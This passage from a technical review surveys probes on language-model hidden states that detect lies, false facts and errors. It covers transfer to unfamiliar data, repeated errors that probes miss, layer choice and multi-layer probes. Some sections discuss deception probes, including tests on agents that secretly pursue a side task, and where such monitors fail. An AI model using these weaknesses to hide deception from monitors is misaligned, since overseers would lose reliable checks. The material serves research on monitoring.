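The probes lost much of this accuracy on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of lies in one dataset, then compared how often the probes flagged honest responses. A probe trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest responses for Llama and 1.9% for Qwen. Training on MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure, raised the rates to 3.7% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. Training on simple true and false statements led to a rate of 14% for Llama. The two model families therefore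 differed more here than their nearly equal scores on familiar data would suggest.

The probes' performance also depended on which model had written the responses. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on text from other models and tested it on the 8B Llama model's own responses, it flagged more than half of the honest ones at high detection rates. When they instead trained on a model's own responses and tested on text from other models, the false-positive rate was much higher at 70B than at 8B.

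More varied training data may help probes more on larger models. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 types and tested them on agents that secretly pursued a side task during ordinary work. In this new situation, every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones, and adding training data kept improving the scores. But even the simplest probe in the study averages the scores of separate probes on several layers, so the result may not hold for single-layer probes.

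The Apollo probe on the 70B model also transferred well, whereas the probes in the informal replication, on models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly did not. Model size could explain the difference, but the two experiments used different training data, and the small models didn't write the lies they were tested on. Kumar's comparison is closer to a fair test of how size affects single-layer probes, because it uses the same datasets and one model family throughout. In it, probes on the 27B model transferred no better than those on the 1B model.

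## Mistakes that a model's own activations do not reveal

Unlike a lie, a falsehood that the model has learned as fact may not conflict with what the model represents as true, so a probe may have little to detect.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. Probes detected these errors less well than other wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.81 compared with 0.91. As models grow, these repeated errors stay about as frequent or become more frequent, while other errors become much rarer. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors that a probe has to detect in a larger model.

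Carmichael (2026) argues in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that some models have almost no readable error signal at any layer beyond what their output already shows. But the study measures how badly a model predicts text, not whether a statement is true.

### Finding the answers that never change

Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer that a model keeps repeating a self-consistent error. They identified these errors in four steps:

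1. The model answers each question once at temperature zero, a setting at which it always picks the most likely next token.
2. Llama-3.1-70B compares the answer with the reference answer and labels it right or wrong. In a manual check of 300 labels, people disagreed with one.
3. The model answers each question it got wrong 15 more times at temperature 0.5, which sometimes lets it pick less likely tokens.
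4. A language-inference model checks whether the answers imply one another. If all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent. Otherwise it is inconsistent.

For example, the lightest widely used structural metal is magnesium, but one model always answered aluminum. Tan and colleagues found the same mistake in blogs and informal articles. They suggest the model may have learned it from its training data, but they didn't have access to that data.

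The table gives the number of errors of each type on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |
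| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or become more frequent as models grow. That is true over the full range of model sizes, but most of the increase happens below 8 billion parameters. The number of self-consistent errors fell by 21% from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B and by 26% from Qwen2.5-7B to 72B, while inconsistent errors fell by more than half in both comparisons. The early increase may simply be because very small models seldom give the same answer 16 times, whether it is right or wrong.

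### Scores of four kinds of detector

Tan and colleagues tested four kinds of detector on both types of error. The first averages the log-probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer. The second, P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures how likely the model is to call it true. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The fourth is a single-layer probe that reads the final token at the layer with the best validation score. The probe is nonlinear, a small neural network with three hidden layers of its own.

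To make the comparison fair, they built one dataset for each type of error, with the same number of wrong answers in each. The table gives average AUROCs for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
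| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost by definition, because it measures how much a model's answers vary, and Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary. The probe's result is more informative because the probe doesn't use the repeated answers. Its error roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19. A likely reason is that an ordinary error probe partly detects the model's uncertainty, which is mostly absent from these errors.

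Still, an AUROC of 0.81 is far above chance, so the hidden states do contain some information about self-consistent errors. More labels might improve detection. SciQ yielded only 952 such errors for Qwen2.5-7B, and Wu and Wei found that probe error usually keeps falling well beyond a thousand labels.

The study includes only one comparison of probe scores between model sizes in the same family. The probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors was lower for Qwen2.5-14B than for Qwen2.5-7B, falling from 0.83 to 0.75 on SciQ and from 0.86 to 0.85 on TriviaQA. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the two models made different errors, but these results show no sign that self-consistent errors are easier to detect in larger models.

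Even if the probe stayed equally good at detecting each type, its overall score would fall as the mix changed. Let *s* be the share of self-consistent errors among all errors. A single probe's overall score is then

$$\text{AUROC} = s\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-s)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{inconsistent}}.$$

The probes for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.863 and 0.947 on the two types of TriviaQA error. If those scores stayed fixed while *s* rose from 7% to 29%, as it does between the 3B and 72B models, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.941 to 0.923 and probe error would rise by about 30%. This is only an illustration, because Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type and didn't probe the 72B model's answers.

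*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a similar pattern for detectors that use only a model's output. On TriviaQA, the best detector of each kind had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B but 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. Chauhan attributes the drop to a shift toward errors that a model repeats confidently. However, the two models differ in much more than size.

### Why a false belief may look like knowledge

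One explanation is that the model represents the falsehood as true. A probe that accurately reads this representation would then give the wrong answer a low error score. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for a version of this idea.

Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B completed factual sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might write "Chicago" because its training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. In the paper's example, the same association gives the right answer when the sentence is about where he studied. For a little-known person, the model may have no useful association and write a plausible city.

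Cheang and colleagues separated these two kinds of mistake by stopping the model from passing information from the subject's name to later tokens and measuring how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, they classified the mistake as associated, meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. For Llama-3-8B, this gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated mistakes.

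A probe on the last token at the last layer detected Llama's unassociated mistakes with an AUROC of 0.93, but its associated mistakes with only 0.69. For Mistral, the scores were 0.92 and 0.63. By layer 25 of Llama-3-8B, the hidden states for associated mistakes had spread out like those for correct answers and largely overlapped with them, while those for unassociated mistakes formed a separate cluster.

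Associated mistakes were also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of Llama's completions for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 14% for those with the most. As a share of mistakes, they rose from about 1% to 29%. Larger models know more about more subjects, so more of their remaining mistakes may be associated ones, which would fit the rising share of self-consistent errors. Cheang and colleagues didn't compare model sizes, so this link is an inference.

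The measurements show that mistakes based on learned associations resemble correct answers inside the model. Cheang and colleagues go further and conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. But their probe still scored above 0.5, and it read only the last layer, which may not be the best layer to probe. Chauhan found that a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B fell to chance on confident answers to unanswerable questions, while a middle layer still carried a weak signal.

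Neither Cheang and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues show that the model represents these falsehoods as true. One could test this by training a probe on facts that the model clearly knows and applying it to the repeated mistakes. If the probe scored "aluminum" as confidently true, that would directly support the explanation. The two studies select mistakes differently, one by repetition and the other by dependence on the subject, and nobody has measured how much the two groups overlap.

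### Adding a probe on a second model

Models often differ in the errors they make consistently. Tan and colleagues measured how many of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors other models repeated just as consistently. Qwen2.5-14B shared 29% of them on SciQ and 14% on TriviaQA, while Llama-3.1-70B shared 16% and 5%. A second model has therefore often learned something that conflicts with the first model's mistake.

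Tan and colleagues use this in what they call a cross-model probe:

1. The first model answers the question, and a probe on its hidden states gives the answer a score $s_M$.
2. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, without writing anything.
3. A separate probe, trained on the second model's hidden states, gives the same answer a score $s_V$.
4. A weighted average combines the two scores:

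$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V.$$

Tan and colleagues used validation data to choose the weight λ, which lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0.5 also improved the result, whichever second model they tried.

Averaged over the same four models and two question sets, the cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When the researchers trained on one question set and tested on the other, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83. Each gain closes about 30% of the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1. Detection of inconsistent errors also improved slightly.

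The gain depends heavily on the second model. The table shows how much each one added to the Qwen2.5-7B probe's AUROC on self-consistent errors.

| Second model | Gain on SciQ | Gain on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.054 | 0.085 |

At each size, the model from the other family helped more, as one would expect if models in the same family share more mistakes, but size mattered most. Larger second models also worked best with a larger λ, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the second model's ability to answer correctly. That limits the method for the largest models, because there is no much larger model to check them. Tan and colleagues didn't test a 70B model's answers with a second model of similar size, which would be the more relevant case.

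The method takes less computation than sampling. According to Tan and colleagues, methods that compare sampled answers from two models need 10 to 20 extra generations per question, whereas this one needs a single pass through the second model. But single-layer probes are attractive because they add little computation, and this method loses much of that advantage. The computation needed to read a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so having a 70B model check a 7B model's answer takes about ten times as much as having the 7B model read it. The method also requires keeping the second model in memory and training a second probe.

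*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) reduces the computation needed for sampling by consulting the second model only when the first model's answers show moderate agreement. This would miss most self-consistent errors, because the first model's answers agree completely in those cases. *Grounding Probes* (2026) and *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) rely on an outside model that reads the text, without using the first model's hidden states.

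### Removing what the output already shows

Carmichael tests whether a probe adds anything to the confidence visible in the model's output on ordinary text. The model reads Wikipedia articles, and Carmichael records its loss for each token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a high loss means a bad prediction.

Much of the loss is predictable from confidence. If the model's favorite next token has a probability of only 0.2, the loss will usually be high, and no probe is needed to see that. The interesting cases are those in which the model is equally confident about two predictions and only one of them is right. Carmichael isolates these cases as follows:

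1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from two numbers, the probability of the model's favorite token and the length of the hidden state as a vector.
2. Label a token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts and 0 if it is not.
3. Train a linear probe on one layer's hidden states to predict this label.
4. Rank the test tokens by probe score, by loss and by the two numbers from step 1. Use regression to remove from the first two rankings whatever the other two explain.
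5. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the probe ranking and what remains of the loss ranking.

The result is a partial correlation, which is 0 if the probe adds nothing to the two numbers and 1 if what remains of the two rankings after controlling for those numbers matches perfectly. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the ordinary rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514, and the partial correlation was 0.289. On average over 14 models, controlling for the two numbers removed 60% of the correlation.

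Some of the remainder comes from the output. When Carmichael also controlled for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over all tokens, the partial correlation for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.240 to 0.103. How much a probe seems to add therefore depends on how fully one controls for the output.

### Models that lose the signal

The table gives the partial correlations with the two standard controls, using the best layer that Carmichael selected for each model.

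| Models | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, six sizes from 0.5B to 32B | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| GPT-2, four sizes from 124M to 1.5B | 0.29 to 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini | 0.31 and 0.30 |
| Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | 0.22 and 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 |
| Pythia 70M, 160M, 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B | 0.21 to 0.38 |
| Pythia 410M and two versions of 1.4B | 0.10 to 0.11 |

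Carmichael defines a model's signal as collapsed when the partial correlation is no higher than about 0.15 at every layer measured and little or nothing remains after a further control. This control removes whatever a small neural network can predict from the last layer about the loss. By this definition, the signal collapsed in the two larger Llama models and three Pythia models. Using small neural networks as probes didn't restore it to the level of the other models.

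Some signal can remain after collapse. For Pythia 1.4B, the partial correlation of 0.106 was higher than Carmichael got from any of ten probes trained on shuffled labels. Pythia 1.4B also predicts text better than Pythia 1B, which kept its signal, so collapse doesn't mean that a model is worse at its task.

The practical difference may be small too. When the probe and output confidence each flagged 20% of tokens, the probe caught 14.5% of Mistral 7B's errors that confidence missed, compared with 12.0% for the collapsed Llama 3.1 8B. Here an error is any token with above-median loss. On GPT-2, the probe caught 14.9%, while random flagging would have caught 13.0%.

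Carmichael attributes collapse to the combination of architecture and training. The best evidence comes from the Pythia family, whose models were all trained on the same text in much the same way. The three models that collapsed are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens). Larger and smaller models kept their signal, so size alone doesn't explain the loss. But no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from these data which of the two matters, or whether something else does.

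Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, yet their partial correlations are 0.31, 0.09 and 0.24. These differences between families must come from training or from finer details of the design.

The signal also changes during training. In Pythia 1.4B it was 0.297 at the first checkpoint measured, fell to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 and ended at 0.106. In Pythia 1B it dropped to 0.134 partway through and ended at 0.246. Either model could have been classified differently if training had stopped at another point. The results therefore give more support to the claim that a model of any size can lack this signal than to the title's claim that architecture determines it.

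### Whether this conflicts with the size law

Wu and Wei found that probe error falls steadily with model size in every family they tested, while Carmichael found no steady improvement. In Qwen2.5, the only family in both studies, Carmichael's partial correlations showed no clear trend as size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.215, 0.275, 0.263, 0.255, 0.214 and 0.237).

These results are compatible because the studies measure different quantities. Wu and Wei's probe gives one score to a finished statement, which they label true or false. Carmichael's probe scores every token of ordinary text, and each token is labeled by whether the model predicted the next token worse than its confidence implied. An unexpected word in a true sentence counts as an error in Carmichael's study but not in Wu and Wei's. Unlike Wu and Wei, Carmichael also removes output confidence.

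Carmichael's own tests confirm that the signal has little to do with truth. For post-trained Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56 on confident false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The base versions of the Qwen and Mistral models, and Phi-3 Mini, had kept their signal on Wikipedia text. So a signal can be readable in Carmichael's sense without giving useful warning of the errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

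Collapsed models may still carry some error signals. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the collapsed models, Tan and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on self-consistent errors, compared with about 0.63 for token probability. However, they used the post-trained model and a nonlinear probe, and the probe may partly detect which questions are hard. Hollinsworth and colleagues' single-layer probes also separated familiar lies almost perfectly in Llama models of every size they tested.

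Carmichael's control raises a question about the size law because Wu and Wei's probes may partly track how likely a statement is. Their results don't show how much of the improvement with size would remain after removing output confidence. Wu and Wei also tested no Llama or Pythia models, so it is unknown whether the size law holds in the two families where Carmichael found a collapse.

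## Which layers carry the error signal as models get deeper

A single-layer probe can be placed at more layers in a deeper model. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, for example, and Qwen2.5-72B has 80. In this family, the best layer for detecting false facts is between 64% and 80% of the way through the model at every size. Results for other tasks and families are much less consistent, partly because some studies chose the best layer using very few examples.

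### Best layers by task and model

Wu and Wei, Yuan and colleagues, Kumar, and Yeats and colleagues all fitted separate probes to several layers of each model. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) did the same for three quantised models, which store each weight in 4 bits to save memory. Aiersilan gave the models 400 true and false answers or claims from each of four test sets, three in ordinary language and one of simple generated facts. The table covers only the three ordinary-language sets.

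For false facts, the last column shows how much higher the probe error is at the last layer than at the best layer. For lies, it gives a 95% interval for the position of the best layer.

| Task | Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Shape or width of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 higher at the last layer |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 higher |
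| False facts | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 higher |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 higher |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 31 | 65% | 0.022 higher |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 45 | 70% | 0.025 higher |
| False facts | Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 higher |
| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 27 | 96% | — |
| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | — |
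| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 16 | 57% | — |
| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 39 | 81% | — |
| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 32 | 50% | — |
| Faulty mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 64 | 80% | — |
| Lies on instruction | Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 8 | 31% | 27% to 96% |
| Lies on instruction | Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 33 | 97% | 3% to 94% |
| Lies on instruction | Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 23 | 48% | 38% to 98% |
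| Lies on instruction | Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 27 | 44% | 15% to 98% |
| False answers, quantised | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 to 17 | 41% to 53% | smooth change with depth |
| False answers, quantised | Mistral-7B | 32 | 14 to 18 | 44% to 56% | smooth change with depth |
| False answers, quantised | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 to 20 | 68% to 71% | smooth change with depth |
| Wrong tool calls | 14 models, 7B to 70B | varies | — | middle to late | AUROC mostly above 0.80 |

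The curves for false facts are the most reliable, because Wu and Wei fitted every probe with 100,000 labels. At the first layer, the probes' error is 0.40 to 0.48, close to guessing. At every model size, it falls to a minimum at a later layer and then rises again. A likely reason is that the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which may depend little on whether the statement was true.

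The last layer's extra error over the best layer shrinks from 0.084 on the 0.5B model to 0.018 on the 72B model, but the best layer's error shrinks too. With a million labels, the best layer's last-token error was about 0.26 on the smallest model and 0.06 on the largest. If the errors with 100,000 labels were similar, reading the best layer instead of the last removed about a quarter of the error at both sizes. A study that reads only the last layer should therefore find about the same proportional drop in error as one that reads the best layer, but its AUROC gain from 0.5B to 72B would be 0.066 larger.

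### Layer numbers and relative depth

If a developer finds that layer 16 works best in the 24-layer model and then probes layer 16 of the 80-layer model, the probe will be only 20% of the way through the model, 48 layers before the best layer.

Relative depth is a better guide. For the five sizes from 1.5B to 32B, the layer two thirds of the way through the model is within three layers of the best one. For the 72B model, this rule gives layer 53, which is 11 layers too early. Counting back eight layers from the end, where the best layer is in the smallest model, comes closer for 72B but misses by nine layers at 14B and 11 at 32B.

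The position of the best probe layer may depend more on a model's number of layers than on its number of parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have 28 layers, and their best layers are 18 and 19, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters. This is only one pair, but it shows that the best layer does not necessarily move much as a model gets larger.

The best relative depth varies by model family. On the same three ordinary-language test sets, Aiersilan found the best layer at 41 to 56% of depth in Llama and Mistral but at 68 to 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen result is close to the 68% that Wu and Wei found, even though they used different statements and the base model at full precision.

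The selected layer can also differ between tasks. Yuan and colleagues write that the signal for faulty mathematics is concentrated between 70 and 85% of depth, but the layer they selected lies in that range for only three of their nine models. It is at 25% of depth in Phi-3.5-mini and 96% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For the 3B and 72B Qwen models, they selected the same layer as for false facts, while for the other four the two layers are three to 13 apart. Mathematics may depend on different layers, but with only 100 problems per model, chance could also produce differences of this size.

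For lies told on instruction, the curves are too flat to locate a best layer. Kumar repeatedly resampled the examples and recorded which layer scored best each time. For the 27B model, the 95% interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61 of 62. For the 4B model, the middle estimate from resampling was layer 6, while the ordinary comparison in the table gave layer 33. The two methods also covered different layers, because the ordinary comparison left out the first 30%, where the instruction to lie might affect the result more directly. For the 1B model, the ordinary comparison gave layer 8, the earliest layer it included.

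Boxo and colleagues found that deception probes work best about two thirds of the way through a model. All four of Kumar's intervals include that depth, but they are so wide that almost any rule about the best depth would fit them.

Probes on two layers of Gemma 3 27B scored nearly the same on plain answers but differed widely on answers in unfamiliar styles. The choice of layer can therefore matter even when scores on familiar data are flat across layers. Developers who expect the style of answers to change need examples of the new styles when they choose a layer.

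The peak for wrong tool calls is also broad. Yeats and colleagues saved every fifth layer, which gives 16 points on the curve for an 80-layer Llama model but only six for a 32-layer one. The six points are about 16% of the model's depth apart, so the curve shows only roughly where the peak is. In the 70B models, probes on the middle layers seemed slightly better at detecting kinds of mistake that were absent from the training data.

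### Bias from choosing the best of many layers

Suppose that every layer of a model has a true AUROC of 0.75. A test on 100 examples, half of them wrong, measures each layer's AUROC with a standard error σ of about 0.05. Some layers will then score above 0.75 by luck. If the chance errors were independent, the highest of *k* scores would on average be

$$0.75 + c_k\,\sigma,$$

where $c_k$ is the average maximum of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 24 layers, $c_k$ is 1.95 and the highest score averages 0.85. For 80 layers, $c_k$ is 2.43 and the average is 0.87. The deeper model appears slightly better although no layer in either model is better than any other.

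The actual bias is usually much smaller, because neighbouring layers contain similar information and their probes make similar mistakes. But it still grows with the number of layers tried and shrinks with the number of test examples. For each model, Aiersilan reported the highest AUROC among 29 or 33 hidden states, on test sets of about 80 examples. On the generated facts, several late layers tied at an AUROC of 1.000, so the position of the best layer was arbitrary. The size advantage that Yeats and colleagues report is less prone to this bias, because they compare scores averaged over the models' full depth instead of each model's best layer.

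The remedy is to choose the layer on different examples from those used to score it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, did this with probes for properties of words, such as the last letter, in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the words into three groups and probe 12 evenly spaced layers, however many layers the model has.
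2. Set one group aside and find the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two.
3. Record that layer's accuracy on the group set aside.
4. Repeat for each group and average the three results.

Simply taking the best layer would have inflated the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. This bias did not grow with model depth. Each task had about 800 examples, so the bias could be larger in a study with only 100.

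Layer selection is not fully separate from testing, because the accuracies used to choose the layer for one group come from probes whose training data included that group. A fully nested procedure would choose the layer using only the training data, then test on the held-out group once. This would correct the score but would not make the position of the best layer more certain. When accuracy varies little across layers, reporting every layer that scores about as well as the best one is more informative.

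### Unstable results in smaller models

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show in *Detection Without Correction* how hard a best score can be to interpret. They put the same 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. Linear probes read the hidden states at five positions, starting just before the first token of the answer, and the paper reports the best AUROC across these positions at the optimal layer. A search over every layer and position would cover 60 combinations in a 12-layer model and 240 in a 48-layer one.

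The best probe on Pythia-160M had an AUROC of 0.58. The model answered only 48 questions correctly, so the AUROC of a probe performing at chance would have a standard error of about 0.04. A score of 0.58 could therefore be the highest of many chance-level results.

The probe's AUROC scores of 0.66 to 0.73 for models with at least 410 million parameters are too high to be due to chance alone, but they don't rise steadily with size or depth. Among the Pythia models, the score rose to 0.73 at 1.4 billion parameters and then fell to 0.66 at 6.9 billion. GPT-2 XL has about as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B but twice as many layers, and its score was slightly lower, at 0.71. For all five models from 410 million parameters up, a simple confidence measure based on the answer's token probabilities did better than the probe.

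Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the probe's disadvantage on Pythia-6.9B as both 0.157 and 0.101. It also says that the signal in Pythia-1.4B is strongest just before the answer, with an AUROC of 0.663, but lists the model's best score as 0.726. Both scores can be correct only if they come from different layers or calculations.

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by shifting the hidden state at the best layer along the direction that separates wrong answers from right ones. This corrected no answers in any model at any of six strengths, so changing the signal at a layer where a probe can read it does not necessarily improve the answer. Still, a result of exactly zero is surprising, because each model had about 180 or more wrong answers and even a random change might be expected to fix a few. The shift may have been too weak to have an effect, or strong enough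 to damage the text.

### What "distributed across layers" can mean

A signal distributed across layers may be the same information repeated at many of them. Each layer adds its update to the hidden state it receives, so information from layer 20 remains at layer 40 unless the layers in between cancel or obscure it. If the signal persists this way, one well-chosen layer contains everything a probe needs.

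Alternatively, different layers may contain different evidence. An early layer might encode that a name is unfamiliar, and a later one that two facts conflict. Suppose that probes on two layers each have an AUROC of 0.80. If both probes give the same score to any given answer, averaging their scores still gives 0.80. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width and their chance variations are independent, the average has an AUROC of about 0.88.

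The error signal may also lie in the relation between layers, so that no single layer shows it. Suppose a number in layer 20 varies evenly between 0 and 100 for reasons unrelated to errors, and layer 21 adds 1 to it whenever the answer is wrong. A probe that reads only this number at layer 21 has an AUROC of 0.51. Subtracting the number at layer 20 leaves 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, which gives an AUROC of 1.

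A linear probe that reads both layers can learn this subtraction, but not every relation between the layers. Suppose each of two layers contains a yes-or-no feature, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is wrong exactly when the two features disagree. Every weighted sum of the two features then has an AUROC of 0.5, so detecting these errors requires a nonlinear probe.

### What the curves can tell apart

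A high score at one layer shows that much of the signal is readable there. The last-token probe on Qwen2.5-72B reaches an AUROC of about 0.94 on false facts, so the signal in that model doesn't lie only in relations between layers. Low scores at every layer, such as Carmichael's on Llama 3.1 8B, are harder to interpret because they could mean either that the signal is absent or that probes need several layers to read it.

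The curves also don't show whether two layers carry the same evidence or different evidence. Two layers can have the same AUROC whether their probes miss the same wrong answers or different ones. Comparing the two probes' scores on each answer would help. Another test is to apply the weights fitted at one layer to the hidden states of another. If they still detect errors, both layers carry the signal in a similar direction. Failure wouldn't rule out shared information, because the second layer may contain it in another direction.

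Kumar tried a version of the weight test on Gemma 3 12B and 27B, but changed both the layer and the kind of deception, so either change could explain a failure.

Acharya and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that information can differ with depth, although they probed for letters instead of errors. When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, probe accuracy on the prompt's last token first peaked about 10% of the way through the network. This peak was about equally high in models of all sizes. The researchers suggest it may occur because the word's spelling passes to the nearby token. Accuracy rose again in the second half of the network, and it rose much more in larger models.

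With probes restricted to the first quarter of the layers, the effect of asking the question no longer grew with model size. It still grew with probes restricted to the second half, on all four tasks whose answers depended strongly on the question. If error signals follow a similar pattern, a search for the single best layer could pick an early layer in a small model and a late one in a large model, and comparing the two models would then mix two different signals.

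### Whether the signal spreads as models grow

None of these studies shows the error signal spreading over a larger share of the network in larger models. In Wu and Wei's false-fact curves, the best layer's relative depth moves up and down as models grow, and the error rises after that layer in every model. Kumar's intervals cover 69, 91, 60 and 84 percentage points of depth in the four Gemma models, with no steady trend. The intervals are a poor measure of spread, because nearly all the scores that decide the best layer may be close to 1.

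The closest hint of spreading comes from the letter probes of Acharya and colleagues. One task was to find a word's most frequent letter. With three worked examples in the prompt, the late signal became easier to read than the information in the word's own tokens at a median of 77% of depth in the eight smaller models and 59% in the eight larger ones. The other three combinations of task and prompt showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers also measured only 12 layers per model, about 8% of depth apart, so they do not treat the result as a finding.

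If the signal occupies the same share of the depth in every model, it covers more layers in a deeper one. The range from 64 to 80% of depth contains four layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 13 in Qwen2.5-72B. A probe may not need to read all 13, since they could hold the same information.

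## Reading several layers at once

A single-layer probe reads a smaller share of a deeper model, so several research teams have built probes that read more than one layer. These usually raise the AUROC by about 0.02 or less over a probe on one well-chosen layer. In Wu and Wei's comparison of seven model sizes, the advantage almost disappeared in the largest models once both kinds of probe had plenty of labels.

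### Four ways to combine layers

The simplest method is to train a separate probe on each layer and average the scores. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, average over all layers of a model:

1. At the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its answer, record the output of every attention head in every layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression to each head's output, and keep the head in each layer that does best on the training data.
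3. For each layer, compute that probe's score $w \cdot h + b$ without squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Average the scores, giving every layer the same weight.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) averages over fewer layers. Its method, LayerMix, ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training data and keeps the best five. It fits a probe to the last token's full hidden state at each of these layers and averages the five probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, it chose layers 17 to 21.

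Another method joins the hidden states of a few layers into one long list and fits a single set of weights to it. In Llama-3.3-70B, four layers give 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 numbers. The resulting probe can subtract one layer's values from another's, which probes trained separately on each layer would not learn to do.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a joined probe and a variant named DRIFT. DRIFT averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at each of four layers, then takes the difference between the two layers in each of the six possible pairs. It also records the length of each difference and how closely the two states point in the same direction. This gives 49,164 numbers, but a linear probe could compute all except the 12 lengths and directional similarities from the joined hidden states.

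Attention over layers gives each layer a weight that depends on the text. In a simple version, the probe learns a list of numbers *q*, compares it with the hidden state $h_l$ of each layer, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

$$a_l = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_l}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\Bigl(w \cdot \sum_l a_l h_l + b\Bigr).$$

One type of probe applies a linear classifier to a weighted average of the hidden states from several layers. Such a probe could rely on one layer to detect a false date and on another to detect a wrong sum. CLAP, which Suresh and colleagues published in 2025, is a probe of this type.

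CC++ reads every layer at every token. Cunningham and colleagues introduced it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. Wu and Wei rebuilt the probe for their experiments:

1. At each token, divide each layer's hidden state by its root mean square, so that all layers have a similar scale, and join them into one list.
2. Apply one set of linear weights to this list to get a score for the token.
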